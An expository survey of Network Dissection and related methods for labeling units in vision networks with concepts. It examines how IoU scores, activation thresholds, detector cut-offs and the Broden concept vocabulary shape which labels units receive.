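# How reliable are segmentation-based concept labels for units in vision networks?

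## How a unit in a vision network gets a concept label

Network Dissection is a method for labeling units in vision networks with words such as "tree", "sofa" or "striped". Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). To choose a label, the method finds the places in a large set of pictures where a unit is most active and compares them with regions already marked as showing each concept. Researchers have since used it on networks that classify images and on networks that generate them.

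### Units, activation maps and concept masks

The networks in question are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer applies a set of learned filters. A filter slides across its input and gives one number at every position, high where the input fits the filter's pattern and low where it does not. The output of one filter is one channel of the layer, and that channel is what "unit" means here. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, let the word cover anything in a network that yields a single number for an input, but the channel is the ordinary case in vision.)

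A unit's activation map is the grid of numbers it produces for one image. This grid is coarse in deep layers. For example, the classifier VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the 512 units in its last convolutional layer each produce a map of only 14 by 14. Each of the 196 values therefore corresponds to a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, although a much larger area of the image influences it.

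Units develop during training without anyone assigning them a concept, and sometimes they correspond to things that are not among the training labels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet unit 150 of the last convolutional layer was most active on airplanes.

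To measure such a match, researchers compare the activation map with a second grid, called the concept mask. For one image and one concept, the mask has a 1 at every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 everywhere else. People can draw the mask by hand, or a segmentation model (a separate network that marks which pixels show what) can produce it.

Researchers want to name units for several reasons. Bau and colleagues thought that a network may split its task into factors that people would recognise, and that finding those factors would then be one way to understand the network. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, point to healthcare, finance and autonomous systems, where users want to know why a model behaves as it does. Names can also help to explain a single decision. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual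 Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, listed the units that contributed most to a classifier's output. For a photograph classified as "fishing", those units were labelled person, tree, river and water. For a photograph of gardening that was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", one of the top units was a table unit that had fired on the ground.

Before 2017, people named units by looking at the image patches that activated each unit most and writing down what the patches had in common. Zhou and colleagues note that this does not scale to large networks, and Network Dissection replaced the human judge with a measurement. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses models that handle both images and text to label convolutional channels in two ResNet-family networks.

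### The 2017 procedure

The method compares activations with concept masks on images from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Broden has 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), and 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels outline a concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

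The procedure first runs every Broden image through the network and stores each unit's activation map. It needs no training and does not alter the network.

Next comes the activation threshold, the value above which a unit counts as active. For each unit $k$, the method pools the values at all positions of all images and finds the level $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

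Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large values do not count as active more often than units with small values. For a layer with 14-by-14 maps, Broden yields about 12.4 million values per unit. About 62,000 of these lie above the threshold, which is slightly less than one position per image on average. The active positions may be spread unevenly, with a unit exceeding its threshold all over one image and nowhere in the next fifty.

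Bau and colleagues then enlarge the coarse map to the size of the concept mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. They centre each value on the part of the image it was computed from. The activation mask, which marks where the unit fires, contains every pixel where the enlarged map is at least $T_k$.

The method then scores the unit as if it were a segmentation model for each of the 1,197 concepts. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them.

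$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the activation mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the concept mask for concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The score ranges from 0, when the masks never overlap, to 1, when they coincide everywhere.

Suppose that on one image the activation mask has 50 pixels, the concept mask has 80, and they share 20. Counting the shared pixels once, the union has 50 + 80 − 20 = 110 pixels, so the IoU is 20/110, or about 0.18. For multiple images, the IoU is the total intersection divided by the total union. If the unit also fires on 40 pixels of a second image that does not show the concept, the IoU falls to 20/150, or about 0.13. Activity outside the concept therefore lowers the score, except in images that have no labels of the concept's category, which the sums leave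 out. For example, a texture photograph in which nobody outlined any objects does not count against an object concept.

IoU penalises a label that is too narrow as well as one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with a toy case that scores whole images instead of pixels. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The label "pet" scores 1 because it fits exactly those three. "Dog" scores 0.67 because it misses the cat, and "animal" scores 0.5 because it includes the three pictures on which the unit doesn't fire.

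Once every concept has a score, Bau and colleagues label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that its score exceeds the detector cut-off of 0.04. They keep only this label even if other concepts also exceed the cut-off. The cut-off is low in absolute terms. Masks of 50 and 80 pixels need to share only 6 pixels to pass. Many units score well above it. On the *Network Dissection* project page, the selected examples from a ResNet trained on scenes include a train unit at 0.293, a dog unit at 0.216 and a house unit at 0.142, while the VGG examples go down to 0.058.

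Finally, the method summarises a layer by counting the different concepts that at least one of its units matches. This count is called the number of unique detectors, and ten dog units add only one to it. Bau and colleagues used it to compare whole networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on single objects.

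### Image generators and segmentation models

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of convolutional layers. The generator's units have activation maps, as a classifier's do, but it makes new pictures each time, so there is no fixed, annotated set to compare the maps with. A segmentation model therefore marks the objects in the generated pictures, and its output serves as the concept masks. One unit in a living-room generator matched "sofa" with an IoU of 0.29, and one in a dining-room generator matched "table" with an IoU of 0.34, across tables of different colours, materials and shapes.

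The word "detector" fits a generator's units badly because they fire before there is any picture, whereas a classifier's units respond to objects already in one. Labeling a generator's unit "sofa" means that sofas tend to appear where the unit was active.

The 2020 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared the VGG-16 scene classifier with a GAN that generates kitchens. The same segmentation model, with a vocabulary of 1,825 concepts, supplied the concept masks for both, and the study changed the threshold to the top 1% of values. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier, Bau and colleagues found units matching 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The generator's richest layer was in the middle of the network, with 19 units matching whole objects and 41 matching parts of objects. The study also reports that both types of network, when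 trained on natural scenes, contain units that match "tree", although the training never supplied that concept.

This method is still in use. La Rosa and Gilpin take their concept masks from a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. They look for a short logical formula, such as "(cat and white) or dog", instead of a single word, and they too choose the candidate with the highest IoU.

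### Three claims behind one label

A "tree unit" is a unit whose activity overlaps with trees. Readers may also take the label to mean that the unit responds only to trees or that the network uses it for trees, but the procedure doesn't measure either of these.

A unit's label often suggests more overlap with the concept than there is. The airplane unit in VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.09, which means that of all the pixels in its activation mask or in an airplane, 91% are in just one of the two. The unit still gets the label "airplane" because no other concept in the vocabulary matches it better.

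The evidence that a unit responds only to its labelled concept is weaker. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, using labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes. On average, bus pictures excited the units more than other pictures did. But none of the units met an older standard for object detectors, which requires that more than three quarters of the images that excite a unit most belong to one class. Gale and colleagues concluded that the name "object detector" is unjustified.

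Some of this conflict arises because any one object is rare, so a unit can respond much more strongly to one concept than to others and still have most of its activity come from other things. Bau and colleagues also tried their airplane unit on ImageNet, where a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on the rest. If both rates are 85.6%, then 14.4% of the other photographs also pass the threshold. Since airplanes fill only 2 of the 1,000 classes, about one in 85 of the photographs that pass would show an airplane.

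In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) considered both whether a unit encodes only one concept and whether it encodes that concept fully, so that the network needs no other units for it. They compared single units with weighted combinations of all the units in a layer and found many cases in which neither was true.

The claim about use concerns the unit's effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of which inputs make a unit active from explanations of what the unit does to the output, and an IoU score provides only the first kind. Bau and colleagues make the same point about generators, where a unit that correlates closely with an object in the picture may not be what produces it. The usual test is ablation, setting the unit's output to zero and seeing what changes.

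Removing a unit from a generator gives a fairly direct result, since the trees in the picture either shrink or stay. A scene classifier outputs only scene types, so its response to trees can't be seen in the same way. In the 2020 study, the four units whose individual removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. This is good evidence that the network uses those units to recognize ski resorts. It is a further inference that the network uses the tree unit to register trees, rather than some pattern of dark shapes against snow that usually comes with trees, and this inference depends on the label being right.

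## The activation threshold, the cut-off and the overlap score

Researchers choose both the activation threshold and the detector cut-off, and these choices strongly affect which units get labels. The two also interact, because the size of the activation mask limits the IoU that any concept can reach.

### Three sets of settings

| Study | Activation threshold | Detector cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | top 0.5% of the unit's values | IoU above 0.04 |
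| Bau and colleagues, 2018 (*GAN Dissection*) | a separate value for each unit and concept | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | top 1% of the unit's values | IoU above 0.04 |

With the 2017 and 2020 settings, a unit has one activation mask, which the method compares with every concept. *GAN Dissection* instead looks for a new threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept. It picks the one at which the activation mask is most informative about the concept mask:

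$$t_{k,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_{k,t};\, L_c)}{H(M_{k,t},\, L_c)}$$

Here $M_{k,t}$ is the activation mask of unit $k$ at threshold $t$, and $L_c$ is the concept mask. The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in one mask reduces uncertainty about whether it is in the other. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 when each mask fully determines the other. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of images, so the search couldn't raise the scores by fitting chance patterns in the images used for scoring.

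As a result, a unit's scores for "sofa" and "ceiling" come from different activation masks. The search also tends to raise scores, since it can adjust the size of the activation mask to the size of the concept. The sofa unit's IoU of 0.29 therefore does not show that it is a better detector than the ResNet dog unit, which scored 0.216 with the fixed 2017 threshold.

The extra condition in *GAN Dissection*, pixel accuracy, is the share of pixels that the two masks either both include or both leave out. This condition only matters when at least one of the masks is large, because two small masks both leave out most of the pixels. For example, if a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that never fires has a pixel accuracy of 0.90.

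### The highest score a concept can reach

Suppose the activation mask covers a share $q$ of all pixels, the concept mask covers a share $p$, and a share $i$ lies in both. The union is then $p + q - i$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{i}{p + q - i}$$

This score rises with $i$, and $i$ can't be larger than the smaller of the two masks. The best case is therefore the one where the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one:

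$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

With the 2017 threshold, $q$ is about 0.005, though enlarging the coarse activation map can shift it a little. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels can therefore have an overlap score of at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, even if the unit fires on nothing else. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. Doubling $q$ to 0.01, as the 2020 study did, raises this limit to 25%.

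The next table gives the ceiling for concepts of several sizes with the 2017 threshold. It also gives the IoU expected by chance, derived in the next part, and the share of the unit's active pixels that must show the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04. That share is $\frac{0.04}{1.04}(1 + p/q)$.

| Share of pixels showing the concept | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance | Active pixels that must show the concept |
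|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | cannot reach 0.04 |

The same cut-off therefore sets very different standards for small and large concepts. A unit can count as a detector of a small concept even if more than 90% of its activity is elsewhere, while a detector of a large concept must have nearly all of its activity on that concept. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. To be matched to a colour of that size, a unit must have at least 74% of its activity on it, yet its IoU can't exceed 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never become a label.

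A concept can also be too small to pass the cut-off, because it must cover more than 0.04 × 0.005, or 0.02%, of the pixels. In Broden, this is about as many pixels as 13 full images contain. (The minimum is lower if some of the unit's activity falls in images that the sums leave out.) Broden admits concepts with as few as 10 images. An object that fills a tenth of each of 10 images covers only one full image's worth of pixels, so no unit with its activity spread over the whole collection could reach the cut-off for it.

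The problem is worse for image generators that produce one kind of room, because the same large objects recur across their images. With the top 0.5% of values, a sofa unit could reach an overlap score of 0.29 only if sofas covered less than 1.8% of the pixels, which is implausible for pictures of living rooms. A separate threshold for each concept avoids this. The 2020 study returned to a fixed share of values for its kitchen generator, so the 25% limit applies there.

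These calculations assume that $q$ is the same wherever the method computes an IoU, which isn't quite true of the 2017 procedure. It sets the threshold on all of Broden but scores a texture, for example, only on images with texture labels. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 images, roughly a tenth of the collection, have texture labels. On those images, $q$ would be about 4.8% instead of 0.5% if they contained all of a unit's above-threshold activity, and close to zero if the unit rarely fired on them. The ceiling for the same texture can therefore differ considerably between two units in the same layer.

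### Is 0.04 too low?

If the activation mask and the concept mask are unrelated, a share $p$ of the active pixels will show the concept anyway. The intersection is then $pq$, and the expected score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq} = q \cdot \frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

The last fraction is at most 1, so the chance level never exceeds $q$. With the 2017 threshold, the chance level is at most 0.005, so an IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times what an unrelated unit would score. With the top 1%, it is at least four times.

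This helps to assess an objection from philosophy. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence for single units representing human concepts is very weak. He points out that even the best examples in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and calls the cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and unexplained. He adds that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units exceed the cut-off, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

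The cut-off overlap score of 0.04 is a weak match. If the unit's mask and the concept's mask are the same size, 92% of the unit's active area is outside the concept, and 92% of the concept's pixels don't activate the unit. But 0.04 is well above chance, so the cut-off rules out units that have nothing to do with the concept.

But the factor of eight applies only to one concept chosen in advance. The method takes the best score among 1,197 concepts, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Sampling error raises the best chance score further when few images show the concept. The factor is also smaller where $q$ is above 0.5%. In the extreme texture case above, $q$ is 4.8% and the texture covers one forty-seventh of the pixels, so the chance level is 0.015, and 0.04 is less than three times that.

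Freiesleben's point about the best examples is less convincing, because an IoU of 30% is high for this kind of measurement. The segmentation model that supplied the concept masks in 2020 was built to outline things, and Bau and colleagues report that its mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. A unit in a scene classifier wasn't trained to do this, and its activation map is much coarser. Some of the unmatched concepts are too large or too rare for any unit to match with these settings, so failing to find a match doesn't show that the network lacks them.

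The larger problem with low scores is that they are ambiguous. Two very different units can both have an IoU of 0.10 with the top 0.5% threshold. One exceeds the threshold only on its concept, which covers 5% of the pixels. The other has a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, and 82% of the pixels where it exceeds the threshold are outside that concept. The first unit can reasonably be said to respond only to its concept when it is strongly active, but the second cannot.

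Two further numbers separate these cases. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting them alongside IoU. Activation coverage, $i/q$, is the share of active pixels that show the concept, and detection accuracy, $i/p$, is the share of the concept's pixels that are active. IoU combines the two:

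$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{activation coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{detection accuracy}} - 1$$

The first unit has an activation coverage of 100% and a detection accuracy of 10%, while the second has 18% for both. Recent work with logical formulas gives an idea of typical values. In one test on a scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin obtained an average IoU of 0.179 for one range of activations, with an activation coverage of 0.255 and a detection accuracy of 0.376. About three quarters of the activity in that range was therefore outside the regions the formulas described. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores for single words because, as La Rosa and colleagues note, a longer formula can raise the IoU artificially.

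In *GAN Dissection*, $q$ can vary, so 0.005 no longer limits the chance level. Suppose a concept covers 12% of the pixels and the search selects a threshold that makes 12% of the pixels active. Two unrelated masks of this size have an expected IoU of 0.064 and a pixel accuracy of 0.79, which is enough to pass both conditions. If the unit is unrelated to the concept, the mutual information is zero at every threshold, so the search does not favour this one. But a slight association might be enough for the search to select it. For concepts of about this size, a score just above 0.05 is therefore very weak evidence. The sofa and table units, at 0.29 and 0.34, score well above chance unless sofas and tables fill a very large part of the picture, since even two unrelated masks that each cover 30% of the pixels have an expected IoU of only 0.18.

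### What changes when the settings change

Bau and colleagues (2017) defend their cut-off by saying that their qualitative results are "insensitive to the IoU threshold", because a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. The claim is about comparisons between networks, such as ResNet having more unique detectors than AlexNet.

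*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports a similar check for a different labeling method, CLIP-Dissect, which scores labels with a model trained on images and text. Varying the similarity cut-off changed how many units counted as interpretable, but later layers still had more of these units and still represented more complex concepts. With a very high cut-off, no units counted as interpretable. *Concept-Monitor* also recommends choosing a new cut-off for each labeling method, so a value such as 0.04 has no meaning outside the method it came from.

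We can't infer much about an individual unit from either result. Changing the cut-off can't change a unit's label from "sofa" to "bed", because the highest-scoring concept stays the same. It can only add or remove the label. The lowest-scoring VGG example on the *Network Dissection* project page has an IoU of 0.058, so it would lose its label with a cut-off of 0.06, even if ResNet still ranked above VGG.

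The activation threshold can change a unit's label. Suppose wheels cover 0.4% of the pixels in a set of images and cars, including their wheels, cover 4%. A unit responds most strongly to wheels and less strongly to the rest of the car. Among its top 0.5% of positions, 40% are on wheels and 80% are somewhere on a car. The IoU is 0.29 for "wheel" and 0.10 for "car", so the unit gets the label "wheel". A lower threshold includes the top 2% of positions, of which 16% are on wheels and 65% are on cars. The IoU for "wheel" falls to 0.15 and the IoU for "car" rises to 0.28, so the label changes to "car" even though the network is the same.

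*GAN Dissection* reports a similar case. People labeled one living-room unit "sofa" after looking at the 20 images that activated it most, but the automatic method labeled it "ceiling". Bau and colleagues explain that the method counted many activations on ceilings in the rest of the 1,000 images. The human label describes the unit's strongest activations, while the automatic label describes a wider range of them.

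Measurements across many units show the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues found that a tighter threshold identifies fewer objects, while a looser one favours colours, textures and large regions. La Rosa and colleagues tried different thresholds on 100 randomly chosen units and also found that colours became more common and objects less common as the threshold fell. The ceiling on IoU predicts part of this, because a larger activation mask makes higher scores possible for large concepts and lowers the scores of small ones.

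These results are about categories, so they probably understate how many labels change. For example, a unit whose label changes from "sofa" to "bed" is still an object unit. A direct count of the units that change label between the top 0.5% and the top 1% would be more useful, but the literature doesn't seem to include one. It would help in comparing the 2017 and 2020 studies, which used different thresholds and vocabularies.

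It is also unclear whether the networks would rank in the same order if the activation threshold, rather than the cut-off, were changed. La Rosa and colleagues argue that a layer may look uninterpretable at high activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse. A fixed threshold excludes a unit's weaker responses, so a ranking based on it compares only the networks' strongest responses.

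The threshold also affects how selective a unit appears. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports how often images without a unit's labelled concept still activate it. For a crosswalk unit, 28% of such images from Google produced some activation, but only 6.8% passed a 20% threshold and 0.5% passed a 60% threshold. For a unit labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, the figure fell from 85% to 2.9%. Part of this fall is automatic, since fewer images of any kind pass a higher threshold. But a reader who saw only the 2.9% figure would think the central-reservation unit was highly specific, when most unrelated images activate it to some extent.

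### IoU compared with other scores

Even with a good threshold, IoU might be the wrong way to compare two masks. Oikarinen and colleagues examined this in 2025 with NeuronEval, a framework that expresses 18 scores from the literature in the same terms. They ran two tests on each score, both starting from a concept that describes a unit well. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass a test, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the units.

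IoU passed, with 93.6% on missing labels and 99.8% on extra labels. Only four other scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1-score always ranks candidates in the same order as IoU, so it isn't really an alternative.

Recall and precision each failed one test, but papers define the two terms differently. In NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as the predictor and the unit's activity as the thing to predict, so recall is the share of active inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Other papers treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two names. By the NeuronEval definitions, recall fell for 0% of units when the concept got extra labels, and precision fell for only 46% when labels were missing. Showing people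 a unit's most active images and asking whether a label fits measures only this kind of recall, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad. IoU is the same under both conventions.

IoU's pass in these tests applies only partly to Network Dissection. The tests cover eight settings, six with vision models and two with language models, and none uses pixel masks. In the vision settings, a label applies to a whole image, such as its ImageNet class or the wing colour of a bird, and a unit has one value per image. The result still carries over to the formula, because the algebra of IoU is the same for images and pixels. It doesn't cover coarse activation maps, badly drawn outlines or the restriction to images with labels of one category. Random damage is also a simplification, but when Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real broader and narrower classes from ImageNet, IoU still scored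 99.8% and 91.6%.

Two details weaken the result somewhat. First, nobody knows the correct concept for hidden units, which are the ones that Network Dissection labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU at the top 0.5% of activations. Damaging this concept is expected to lower the IoU, so the scores of nearly 100% in those settings are weak evidence. Second, the average includes one poor result. When labels were missing, IoU fell in only 56.8% of cases for the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, compared with more than 95% in each of the other seven settings.

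IoU can miss such damage when the concept is much larger than the activation mask. The union then consists almost entirely of the concept, so deleting half of the labels at random shrinks the intersection and the union by nearly the same factor. Suppose a unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 10%. Its IoU is 0.050. This falls only to 0.048 if half of the concept's pixels lose their label at random, but to 0.025 if the labelled area doubles. For concepts much larger than the mask, IoU is therefore much more sensitive to labels that are too broad than to labels that are too narrow. The reverse holds for concepts much smaller than the mask. IoU tends to be higher for concepts about as large as the mask, which is why "wheel" scored higher than "car" in the earlier example even though twice as much of the unit's activity was on cars.

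Scores that don't need an activation threshold avoid this, but they can have other biases. One such score is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) compares it with IoU for one unit of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The AUC was highest for "throne room", "apse" and "fur", and images of these concepts looked much like the unit's most activating images. IoU was highest for "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", whose images looked less similar. "Ocean" had an IoU of 0 although ocean scenes were among the most activating images. This could happen if an image has a high average activation but no position above the threshold.

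However, the comparison uses the most activating images as its standard, which show only the top of the unit's activation range. This version of the AUC also failed the missing-labels test, because it fell for only 53% of units. It tends to favour overly specific concepts, and "throne room" may be an example.

A more direct comparison uses units whose function is known, such as the output units of an ImageNet classifier, each trained to signal one class. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every output unit with every candidate concept and measured how well each score separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation averaged 0.877 on this test across ten settings, and IoU averaged 0.814. Pearson correlation measures how closely a unit's activation rises and falls with the presence of the concept. It uses the activation values themselves, so it needs no activation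 threshold.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation leads because it doesn't reduce activations to yes or no, which discards information and requires a threshold when no single one suits every unit. The results in individual settings fit this explanation. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are all about equally common, IoU scored 0.999 and correlation 1.000. When they added units for broader classes, so that some concepts were much more common than others, IoU fell to 0.876 and correlation only to 0.940. The gap was wider for a network with units trained to recognize attributes of birds, where IoU scored 0.639 and correlation 0.888.

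This suggests that the fixed threshold is a weaker part of the method than the IoU formula. Correlation might therefore improve the labels in Network Dissection, especially for concepts that cover much more or much less than 0.5% of the pixels. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones, and this comparison also used no pixel masks.

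## The concept vocabulary

Network Dissection takes every label from a fixed list, so even a perfect threshold and score can only pick the best word on it. A unit that responds to something not on the list either goes unlabeled, because no concept passes the detector cut-off, or gets the label of a listed concept that overlaps with its activity enough to pass.

### Missing words and nearest words

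A unit may have a recognisable pattern but no label, because the segmentation model lacks the concept. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues describe a unit in their living-room generator that fires consistently on letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. The pattern is easy to see in the images that activate the unit most, but the unit got no confident label because the segmentation model has none for such an abstract shape. In the same layer, people agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units, and 47 of these had no label above the cut-off. Bau and colleagues attribute some of these 47 to missing concepts.

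When the vocabulary has no word for what a unit detects, the unit may get the nearest word instead, and this error is harder to notice because the label looks like any other. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared automatic labels with people's descriptions of units in AlexNet, a small early classifier, after training it on scenes. People described one unit as "horizontal lines", and the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk". Broden has texture words such as "striped", but none for the direction of the stripes. If the human description is right, the unit should also fire on window blinds and stairs, which we would not expect of a crosswalk detector.

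People labelled another unit in the same layer "windows", while the algorithm labelled it "chequered". Broden probably has a label for windows, since segmentation models trained on ADE, one of the two collections that supplied its objects, mark them. The mismatch more likely arose because Broden's textures come from a separate collection of photographs, and the method scores each category only on its own images. The score for "chequered" therefore excludes the unit's responses to photographs of buildings, and the score for windows excludes its responses to texture photographs. A unit that fires on any kind of grid could match both words, and its label would then be whichever scored higher. But the two scores come from almost separate sets of images, and neither measures how well the word describes the unit across both.

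A longer list of concepts would not always help. Bau and colleagues found a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. No common word covers both, so even a complete dictionary would lack a good label for the unit.

### What Broden contains

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Area that a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 | whole image |
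| Objects | 584 | 491 | outlined region |
| Parts | 234 | 854 | outlined region |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | outlined region |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

These counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. More than three quarters of the entries are scenes or objects, and only 58 are textures or colours.

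Broden's limited vocabulary matters most for early layers, because it has few words for the edges, simple patterns and colours that their units tend to respond to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that its colours and textures gave good labels for only a minority of the first-layer units that people could interpret. The shortage also means that an early layer whose units all matched textures or colours could have at most 58 unique detectors, while objects and parts allow up to 818 in a late layer. Part of any rise in unique detectors from early to late layers therefore comes from Broden having more labels for objects and parts.

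Scene concepts are at a disadvantage when their labels cover whole images. If a unit fires only on beds, and a bed fills 30% of each bedroom photograph, the unit's IoU for "bedroom" can't exceed 0.30, while its IoU for "bed" could reach 1. This is true even if beds appear only in bedrooms, which would make the unit's activity equally good evidence of either. Whole-image labels are less of a problem for textures, because the pattern usually fills the photograph.

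Bau and colleagues also simplified the original labels so that every concept corresponds to an English word. They merged labels with a shared synonym and ignored positions such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". Merging gives each concept more images, but it removes distinctions that a network may have learned. For example, a unit that fires only on the front legs of cats can match "cat" or "leg", and both are too broad. If front legs make up a tenth of the area of cats, the unit's IoU for "cat" is at most 0.1.

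The concept list fits some networks better than others. Bau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors because a scene contains several objects, which makes object detectors more useful. The vocabulary may also contribute to the difference, because ImageNet has separate classes for dog breeds such as the cocker spaniel and the Weimaraner, and a list with only "dog" has no separate labels for them.

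The concept vocabulary doesn't determine the results by itself. Bau and colleagues used the same vocabulary for every network they tested, including one that had learned to add colour to colourless images. Almost none of that network's units matched a colour. This difference from the other networks must come from the network itself, and it is consistent with the colourless images the network took as input.

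### Why the count depends on how finely the list divides things

Suppose four units each fire on exactly one breed of dog, and each breed covers 0.5% of the pixels. The number of unique detectors depends on which words are available:

| Word available | Share of pixels | IoU of each unit | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four breeds | 0.5% each | 1.00 | 4 |
| "dog" | 2% | 0.25 | 1 |
| "animal" | 5% | 0.10 | 1 |
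| "living thing" | 15% | 0.03 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network, so a count of unique detectors has no meaning without the concept list. Counts from studies with different lists aren't comparable.

The same problem affects an experiment on layer width. Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, but the number did not rise much further with 1,024 or 2,048 units. They suggest that AlexNet may be able to separate only a limited number of factors, or that only a limited number of concepts may help with the task. The extra units may also have divided concepts more finely than Broden does, which would not raise the count. Freiesleben points out that most of Broden's concepts match no unit even in ResNet, so the list as a whole was not exhausted, but it could still be too coarse for the distinctions the network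 had learned.

Later studies made the list finer by dividing objects into halves, a kind of distinction that Broden had discarded. The segmentation model in *GAN Dissection* recognised 336 object classes but only 29 parts, so Bau and colleagues added four concepts for each object. They drew a box around each separate region of an object and split it into top, bottom, left and right halves. The 2020 vocabulary applies the same rule to its 335 object classes, so 1,340 of its 1,825 concepts, almost three quarters, are halves.

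The halves can turn an object unit into a part unit. Suppose all of a unit's activity is on one kind of object, and the activation mask covers a share $a$ of the object's area. The IoU for the whole object is then $a$. If a share $s$ of the activity lies in the top half, the IoU for that half is

$$\frac{sa}{\tfrac{1}{2} + a - sa}$$

which is higher than $a$ whenever

$$s > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + a}{1 + a}$$

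If the threshold keeps the top 1% of values and an object covers 10% of the pixels, $a$ is 0.1. The unit then gets a part label if just 55% of its activity is in the object's top, bottom, left or right half. Such a small imbalance is weak evidence that the unit represents a part.

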